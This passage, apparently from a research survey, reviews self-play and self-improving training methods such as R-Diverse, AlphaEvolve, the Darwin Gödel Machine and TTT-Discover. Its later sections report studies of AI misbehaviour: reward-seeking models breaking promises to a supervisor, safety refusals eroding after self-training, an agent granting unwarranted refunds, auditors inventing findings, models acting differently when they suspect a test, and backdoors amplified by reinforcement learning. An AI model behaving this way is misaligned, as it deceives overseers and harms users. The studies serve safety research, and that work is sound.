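Removing the whole memory lowered the 4B model's final score to 49.6, somewhat more than measuring similarity by wording instead of solution method, which lowered it to 50.5.

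GPT-4o also judged whether each new question duplicated any of the three closest earlier questions. Under R-Zero the share of duplicates rose from 71% to 84%, and under R-Diverse it fell from 59% to 53%. The absolute figures are probably too high, because GPT-4o was instructed to treat questions that used the same core technique as duplicates and to answer "duplicate" when in doubt. Close matches also become easier to find as the number of stored questions grows each round, which may explain part of R-Zero's rise and makes R-Diverse's fall more convincing.

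R-Diverse adds a question to this memory if between 30% and 80% of the solver's attempts give the same answer, and it stores the majority answer as the label. It uses the Python functions only to measure similarity, not to check answers. One published example asks for each of 20 houses to get a "unique" colour from a palette of 10. This is impossible, but the coding model has instructions to guess what a flawed question meant.

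Replay reuses stored questions, which make up 30% of the solver's later training data. Leaving it out lowered the 4B model's score by 1.4 points, which Li and colleagues attribute to forgetting. Replay also brings back any wrong labels the vote produced.

*Can Self-Play Keep Improving Itself?* (2026) gives a theoretical argument for replay, using a graph of theorems much like Chen and Li's. It assumes a check that each new theorem is one step farther from the starting set than the theorem it came from. Suppose half of the solver's training weight is on the newest theorems and half on earlier ones, and the solver fails on at most a fraction ε of the total weight. Even if every failure is on an earlier theorem, the solver fails on at most a fraction 2ε of the earlier theorems, so after t rounds it can still prove at least (1 − 2ε)t theorems. With ε at 10%, that guarantees at least 80 theorems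 after 100 rounds. If the solver trained only on the newest theorems, the same condition would allow it to forget all the others.

Reusing more past tasks can lower performance. *Search Self-play* (2025), which trains agents to answer questions by searching, stored valid past questions for reuse. The average score over seven benchmarks was 44.4 when it kept all of them and 48.7 when it emptied the store every ten steps. Old questions probably crowded out new ones as the solver improved.

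Other methods keep a smaller record. *OCNR* (Lee, Nam and colleagues, 2026) trains a detector on the problems that the solver has already practised. This one-class detector learns only from examples of familiar problems. It works on the solver's internal representation of a problem, so two problems count as similar if the solver processes them in similar ways. The proposer loses reward for problems that the detector recognises. Lee and colleagues report that this prevented the usual decline on mathematics and coding benchmarks.

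*Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (2026) groups questions into clusters and keeps only each cluster's count from one round to the next. Questions from rare clusters get a larger reward. Old counts gradually fade, so a neglected topic can become rare again. The bonus multiplies the difficulty reward instead of adding to it, so a strange question nobody can solve still gets no reward. As in R-Zero, the scoring depends on a majority vote.

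### Stored programs in AlphaEvolve

When the goal is one excellent solution, past solutions can be more useful to build on than to avoid. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) introduced a Google DeepMind system that improves programs this way. A person supplies instructions, a first program and an evaluator that runs and scores programs. The system puts some of the better programs from its database in a prompt, a language model writes a modified version, and the evaluator scores the result. The language model's weights never change, so everything the system has learned about a problem is in the database.

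Accounts differ on how strictly AlphaEvolve filters the programs it adds to its database. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes a database that takes only correct programs with top scores. According to Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*, a program joins the selection pool once the evaluator has run it and saved its scores. In both accounts, the user's evaluator determines which programs count as good.

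A database that kept only the highest-scoring programs would soon fill with variations of one program. AlphaEvolve can counter this by dividing the population into "islands" that evolve separately, or by using MAP-Elites, which sorts programs into cells by a trait such as length and compares scores only within each cell. A long program with an unusual approach then stays in the database if it outscores the other long programs.

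Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, used AlphaEvolve to look for mathematical constructions. Constructions suit AlphaEvolve well because a short calculation can confirm exactly how good each one is. For one inequality about how strongly a function overlaps with shifted copies of itself, the best upper bound people had found was 1.50973. AlphaEvolve lowered it to 1.5053 and later to 1.50317.

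### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar idea to coding agents that rewrite themselves. An agent here is the code around a language model, including its tools and working procedure. The model itself stays fixed. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would change its own code only after proving the change beneficial. Such proofs are impractical, so the Darwin version tests each change on a benchmark.

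The archive starts with one agent. At each step the program picks a parent from the archive, and the parent studies its own failures, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code. The new version enters the archive if it runs and can still edit a codebase, which it must do to modify itself again. It doesn't have to score higher than its parent. Agents with higher scores and fewer working children are more likely to be picked as parents, but every agent in the archive has some chance.

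Keeping an archive of past versions can beat a greedy search, which always continues from the best version. Suppose agent A solves 30% of the test tasks. One child, B, has a better prompt and solves 34%. Another child, C, has a new editing tool that it often misuses, and it solves 27%. Suppose also that further changes to B never get it past 36%, but clearer instructions for the tool would raise C to 45%. A greedy search would continue from B and miss that gain, while an archive would keep C available for further changes.

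A greedy search discards C and stops at 36%. A simplified selection rule for the archive weights each agent by its score divided by (1 + its number of children).

| Agent | Score | Children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 2 | 10 | 14% |
| B | 34 | 0 | 34 | 48% |
| C | 27 | 0 | 27 | 38% |

If the program picks B first and gets a version that scores 36, B's weight drops to 17 and C still has a 30% chance of being picked in the next step. The program eventually tries C. However, it would make the same attempts on C even if C led to no better versions, and most weak versions probably lead to none.

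In 80 steps, the Darwin Gödel Machine raised its score on SWE-bench, a set of real software issues, from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the best agent solved 30.7% of the tasks, up from 14.2%. The gains persisted with a newer language model than the one used in the search. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%.

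Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, so a search that accepted only improvements would have discarded them and ended this lineage. The evidence is suggestive, but the scores are noisy. Most agents were tested on at most 60 tasks. At a 40% success rate, the standard error on 60 tasks is about 6 points, so a small drop may be noise.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a version without an archive, which did worse on both benchmarks. It always modified its most recent working agent, however bad, so any poor change was passed on to every later agent. A greedy search would have gone back to the best agent instead, so the comparison shows that keeping only the newest version is harmful, but not how much the weaker ancestors added. In another version, the original agent made all the modifications. Performance improved early on, but the gains soon tapered off,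 which suggests that the agents in the full system had become better at modifying code.

A low-scoring version can also lead to better ones. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a successor called the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by a measure of the whole clade, a biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants. In the example, C would get credit for its child's 45%, but only after the search had tried building on C.

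### Training on one problem while reusing its best solutions

AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine leave the language model unchanged. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) introduced TTT-Discover, which combines an archive with reinforcement learning that trains the model on a single problem. It needs only one outstanding solution, and a program scores each solution. Test-time reinforcement learning with majority votes instead trains on a whole set of questions to raise average accuracy.

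The researchers used gpt-oss-120b, an open model, for 50 training steps. In each step, the program picks eight stored solutions and the model makes 64 attempts to improve each one. The archive takes the two best results from each starting solution and keeps the 1,000 best overall, along with the solutions it began with. To pick starting points, the program gives each stored solution the score

Q + c · P · √(1 + T) ÷ (1 + n),

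with the second term scaled to the range of rewards in the archive. Q is the best reward reached from that solution so far, or its own reward if the program has not tried it yet. P is larger for higher-ranked solutions, T is the number of starting solutions tried so far, and n counts how often the program has tried this one or its descendants. After seven tries, the second term is an eighth of what it would be with none, so attention moves to neglected solutions. The program also never picks a solution together with its own ancestor or descendant in the same step.

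TTT-Discover also favours the best attempts during training. Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average reward, and a program that runs in 1,900 microseconds gets only about 5% more reward than one that takes 2,000, even if it breaks the record. TTT-Discover instead weights each attempt by e^(βR), where R is its reward. For each starting solution, it chooses β so that the weights are as concentrated as if the better half of the attempts shared all the weight equally.

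The researchers tested the method with parts removed on one task, writing a GPU program for an operation used in predicting protein structures. Faster programs earned a higher reward, and programs that failed the correctness tests earned zero. The best human entry took 1,371 microseconds.

| Version | Best runtime in microseconds |
|---|---|
| Full method | 1,203 |
| Simpler rule for picking starting solutions | 1,329 |
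| Fixed β | 1,484 |
| Training on the average reward | 1,986 |
| Archive, but no weight updates | 2,061 |
| Weight updates, but no archive | 5,274 |
| Neither | 5,352 |

The archive helped more than weight updates did. The archive alone led to a program that ran 2.6 times as fast as the one from independent attempts, while weight updates alone gained 1.5%. Combining the updates with the archive gave a further 1.7-fold speed-up. A single attempt has limited room for reasoning, so a model that starts from scratch each time can't get far, however well it has learned. A stored solution lets the model continue from an earlier attempt.

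The simpler rule for picking starting solutions, ε-greedy, continues from the best one 90% of the time and picks at random otherwise. Its result was within about 10% of the full method's, so a nearly greedy search was good enough here. Yuksekgonul and colleagues say that too little exploration was a bigger problem in early experiments on other tasks. Each version in the table was run only once, so differences of this size could be partly luck.

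The archive also mattered less on Erdős's minimum overlap problem in number theory, where the aim is to lower a known upper bound. The full method reached 0.380876, but 25,600 independent attempts with the same model reached 0.380906, which was already better than AlphaEvolve's 0.380924. Each attempt was a program that could itself search for up to ten minutes, which may have made stored solutions less necessary. OpenEvolve, an open version of AlphaEvolve, did worse than the independent attempts, at 0.380965. Its prompts grew so long that many answers were cut off, so an archive can also take up room the model needs for reasoning.

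A run costs about $500. The method needs a graded reward because, with a right-or-wrong reward, all failed attempts would score zero and the scores in the archive would not show which was closest.

Entry to the archive depends on correctness tests and measured speed. The competition's organisers reviewed the fastest GPU programs and noted that they store intermediate values as 16-bit numbers. The rules allowed this loss of precision, but the organisers warned that it could make calculations unstable in full-scale use. A program with that shortcut passes the tests and ranks high for speed, so later attempts are likely to start from it.

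## Behaviours that the checks do not see

The competition's organisers found the 16-bit shortcut by reading the fastest programs. The correctness tests and the timer would never have revealed it. Every external check has gaps like this, and they allow two different problems. The first is that some traits have no effect on the score. A model that practises predicting the output of Python programs never has to decide whether to help someone write malware, so its reward doesn't depend on what it would decide. The selection rule alone doesn't change such a trait, but real training can, because the trait depends on the same weights as the skills being trained. The second problem is that other traits raise the score for a reason nobody intended.

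### One worrying chain of thought

Zhao and colleagues noticed a possible case while training Llama 3.1 8B with the Absolute Zero method. The model occasionally produced chains of thought that they found concerning and called the "uh-oh moment". In their published example, the model was writing a difficult program and gave its aim as outsmarting intelligent machines and less intelligent humans.

A single example shows very little. Zhao and colleagues write that such outputs appear "occasionally", but they give no rate and do not compare it with how often the untrained Llama model writes such things. A training run produces many thousands of rollouts, so a few will be strange even if training has changed nothing. They had also prompted the proposer for a program that was hard to work out and had called it an IQ test, so the talk of outsmarting people may echo the instructions. They conclude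 only that future work should include safety-aware training.

### Safety scores before and after self-training

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave safety tests to models from three self-training methods and to the models those methods had started from.

| Method | Starting models | What the tests covered |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5 base models, 7B and 14B, general-purpose and coder | Harmful requests and, for the coder models, requests for malicious code |
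| AgentGen, which generates planning tasks | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | Safe behaviour as an agent |
| SEAgent, which practises using a computer | UI-TARS-7B-DPO | Harmful instructions and hazards such as phishing sites |

The Absolute Zero and AgentGen models all scored lower after self-training, and SEAgent got worse in most categories of risk. The researchers also ran Absolute Zero on two 7B models for 200 steps and tested them every 10 steps. The share of safe responses drifted down throughout, although the tasks the models wrote contained nothing explicitly harmful.

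The Absolute Zero results are hard to interpret because base models have little or no training in refusing requests. A base model can pass a safety test by giving a muddled answer, and may start to fail it because it gets better at following instructions. SEAgent gives clearer evidence that a model can become less cautious. Before self-training it refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites, and afterwards it did neither. But the study compared each model with its earlier version, not with a copy trained on human-written problems. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals, so self-written tasks may be no worse than other tasks.

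Safety scores also fell in systems whose weights never changed. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through real, harmless software issues for three rounds and stored the strategies it learned. With those strategies in its prompt, its refusal rate for malicious code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

In another experiment, a program searched for the best workflow for a coding agent, and the agent's refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The selected workflow generated three solutions and combined them, tending to choose the most detailed one. This is sensible for ordinary programming, but when the request is for malware, the most detailed solution is often the most harmful.

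Traits that nobody scores can change differently from one training run to another. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) had a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model rate its own answers from 0 to 9, without any criteria, and used the ratings as rewards. Most prompts were about the model itself. All 60 runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, yet each produced a model with a somewhat different character. Some trained models claimed human-like feelings, one identified itself as the "Guardian Angel of China", and another praised its own answer as a complete draft worth full marks. This was a toy experiment, and many of the models said yes to any question, so their claims to be conscious mean little. But the results do show how much chance can affect a model's character when no external check judges its answers.

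### Confidence when only correct rollouts count

Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *EPICAR*, argue that training only on correct rollouts harms calibration by making models overconfident, because they never see examples of reasoning that fails. The remedy uses the failures without teaching the model to imitate them. The model still learns to write its correct solutions, but it also reads all its solutions, right and wrong, and learns to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether each is correct. Its confidence is then

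P(yes) ÷ (P(yes) + P(no)).

To measure calibration, the researchers sort answers into groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. If a model is 90% confident in a group of answers and 60% of them are right, the gap is 0.30. The calibration error is the average gap, weighted by group size. The table gives accuracy and calibration error on MATH, with three rounds of training for both methods.

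| Model | Before training | STaR | EpiCaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B | 3.3%, 0.841 | 3.5%, 0.838 | 3.3%, 0.871 |
| Llama 3, 3B | 7.6%, 0.376 | 7.4%, 0.382 | 8.6%, 0.108 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 13.3%, 0.496 | 13.5%, 0.494 | 14.4%, 0.415 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 41.4%, 0.101 | 38.2%, 0.124 | 42.3%, 0.297 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 40.7%, 0.093 | 43.2%, 0.273 | 43.5%, 0.137 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 45.9%, 0.196 | 49.5%, 0.179 | 49.8%, 0.131 |

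These results are better evidence that EpiCaR helps than that STaR harms calibration. STaR made calibration much worse only for the 4B Qwen model. The other five changed little, and three of them improved slightly. EpiCaR had a lower calibration error than STaR on the four larger models but a higher one on the two smallest. On all six, it was better than STaR at giving correct answers more confidence than wrong ones. In the more capable models, this made a confidence-weighted vote over 10 EpiCaR rollouts about as accurate as a vote over 30 from a STaR model.

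### Behaviour that earns reward for the wrong reason

A trait that raises the score can spread much faster than one that drifts. Zhang (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, planted such a trait by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 to call a tool that an attacker controlled. The models rarely called it at first, and the attack succeeded at most 0.2% of the time. The tool always returned the right answer, so calling it earned more reward than working on the problem. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the attack succeeded on 40–98% of inputs like those in training and 13–30% of others.

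Nobody had tampered with the reinforcement learning data, the reward or the training loop, and the answers that earned the reward were correct. The models could also learn other things from the tool's responses, such as a preference for certain brands, which persisted even when they did not call the tool. The answer key did not cover brands, but scoring answers against it reinforced the habit of calling the tool, which introduced the preference.

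In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for a shortcut that nobody had deliberately introduced. They define a reward-seeking model as one that bases its behaviour on what it expects to be rewarded by the grader, meaning whatever process scores its outputs. As long as the grader rewards exactly what the developers want, this model behaves just like one that follows the developers' intentions, so no behavioural test can tell them apart.

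The researchers therefore changed what the model had learned about its grader. They fine-tuned one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and a second copy on documents that stated the reverse. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task. The researchers put the claims in training documents because a capable model might disbelieve them in a prompt, or recognise that it was being tested and change its behaviour.

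They applied this to checkpoints, the saved versions of a model, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards completion | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it trained on any documents. Its behaviour changed because it learned that the grader rewards honesty.

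The trend also appeared in harmless coding style choices, such as which quotation marks to use. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later checkpoints followed the grader's supposed preference more when the documents said it conflicted with that of users or developers. Training had little effect when the documents described a conflict between users and developers. If later checkpoints had simply absorbed the documents better, both effects would have grown. In a separate experiment, a version of gpt-oss-120b that had trained on cheating in tests shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model.

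These findings may not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. That was a course project, and o3's training may have differed in length, variety or other ways, so the two results are compatible. Together they mean that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards does not reliably produce reward-seeking.

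### Why varied training could favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research worked with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research to develop Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework to help test the mostly qualitative arguments about why traits spread. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments (types of task, each with its own way of scoring). Reward-seeking could be one such strategy.

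*Physics of RL* presents a toy model that makes the reasoning easier to follow. Some rollouts involve reasoning about the reward and the rest do not. If p is the share that do, the average reward in one environment is

p · S + (1 − p) · L,

where S is the average reward of the reward-seeking rollouts and L is that of the others. As long as S is larger than L, training increases p. But training also improves the model's ordinary skill at the task, which raises L. If L catches up while p is still tiny, reward-seeking never takes hold.

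Training on a wider variety of environments can make reward-seeking more common, because it gets practice in all of them while the skills specific to each get less. Suppose reward-seeking starts in 0.1% of rollouts and each update raises its odds by about 2%. That boost shrinks by 1% with every update in the same environment, because the model is learning the task by ordinary means. After 1,000 updates in one environment, reward-seeking occurs in only about 0.7% of rollouts. If the same 1,000 updates are split equally among three environments, it occurs in about a quarter of rollouts, and with ten environments it occurs in more than 99%.

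This example assumes that reward-seeking carries over perfectly between environments and that ordinary skills do not carry over at all. In practice, skills such as arithmetic carry over well, so variety favours them too. *Physics of RL* also assumes that reward-seeking has an advantage to begin with, and cautions against taking the model's details too seriously.

If the prediction is right, a common remedy for learned shortcuts may not work against reward-seeking. Developers usually add tasks on which the shortcut fails, but Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that correctly anticipates each new grader will earn full reward on those tasks as well.

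### Whether this applies to self-play

Neither Højmark and colleagues nor Apollo Research trained models on problems the models had written themselves. Their results could apply to self-play only if the model has some idea of what its grader is, and the small base models in most self-play experiments may have very little idea.

Reasoning about the grader would also have to earn more reward than doing the task. When the Absolute Zero Reasoner predicts a program's output, it is rewarded for matching what Python produces, so it has little to gain from guessing what the grader favours. Learned judges leave more room for such guessing. Language Self-Play's solver, for example, began answering most instructions in Python because its reward model scored such answers highly. But the solver could have learned this by trial and error, without reasoning about rewards.

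Finally, the tasks would have to vary in kind and in how they are scored. A proposer can write thousands of different programs, but if one interpreter scores them all by one rule, they may act more like a single environment than thousands. Self-play that combines many kinds of task and judge would be closer to the conditions in the prediction. No published experiment has applied Højmark and colleagues' test to a model before and after self-play, although the open Absolute Zero models would make such an experiment possible.

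### Filters, safety data, merging and repeated tests

Filtering the training data often fails to remove a trait that the checks do not see. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied unwanted traits in a fine-tuned version of Google's Gemini, including confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived scenario. For some small sets of prompts, replacing the responses with another model's removed both traits, while deleting the prompts did not. The traits seem to come from whichever model wrote the responses, not from a few bad examples that a filter could find. The owl-related trait in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* passed through training data that consisted of numbers. In self-training, the model writes its own training text, so developers cannot use another model's responses without giving up the method.

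Safety training has had mixed results. Shao and colleagues gave the general-purpose 7B Absolute Zero model a short round of it after self-play, which raised its share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-play. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) instead used reinforcement learning on scenarios that call for traits such as truthfulness, following earlier work by OpenAI. With gpt-oss-20b, the improvement extended to subjects outside the training and to separate alignment tests. Other models improved much less, perhaps because the training data was not good enough for them or because they had less room to improve. Neither experiment mixed safety examples into self-play from the start, though doing so might prevent some of the damage.

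Developers can also keep the model close to its starting point, either with a KL penalty during training, which slows learning, or by merging, which averages the trained weights with the original ones afterwards. In Yeom and colleagues' experiments, merging lowered the 4B Qwen model's calibration error under STaR from 0.273 to 0.240, still well above the original 0.093, and reduced accuracy by 0.6 points.

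*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Koller, 2026) proves that rewarding only the answer allows the wording of a chain of thought to drift without limit, and that any limit on the drift also limits the reward the model can expect. The drift appeared when models learned tasks that the base model could not already do, which is where self-play is supposed to help most. The proof does not show that this loss of reward is large, and DeepSeek's reward for keeping to one language lowered performance only slightly.

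Testing every checkpoint can show when a change begins, though it does not prevent the change. The steady decline that Shao and colleagues measured every 10 steps would have been visible long before the end of training. Other changes are sudden. In one of their simulations, a customer service agent with a memory of past cases behaved safely for 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating for it, and by round 60 was giving refunds it should have refused.

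Testing only before reinforcement learning would probably miss a trait like the one Zhang planted. If a model shows the trait in 0.1% of rollouts, a test with 300 samples has about a 74% chance of finding nothing. Suppose rollouts with the trait always pass and the others pass 30% of the time. Under the selection rule, the share of rollouts with the trait grows from 0.1% to about 4% in three rounds and 58% in six. A test after each round would probably catch the trait by the third round if somebody knew what to look for.

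Automated auditors, models that question another model to uncover hidden behaviour, could widen the search. The auditors Zhang tried were right in only 4.5% of the cases they flagged. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained better ones, but the auditors exploited the first two rewards by learning to manufacture alarming findings or to announce conclusions they had not established. A reward based on a judge's comparison of two investigations of the same model worked better, and including models with no hidden behaviour in training kept false alarms rare. Trained this way, Claude Haiku 4.5 matched the larger Opus 4.6.

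Reward-seeking is harder to audit because a model that recognises a test may treat it as another grader. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models that noticed a conflict between the grader and the user, concluded that they were being tested, and sided with the user for that reason. Fine-tuning on invented documents reduces this problem, but it requires two extra copies of every checkpoint for each preference the researchers want to test.
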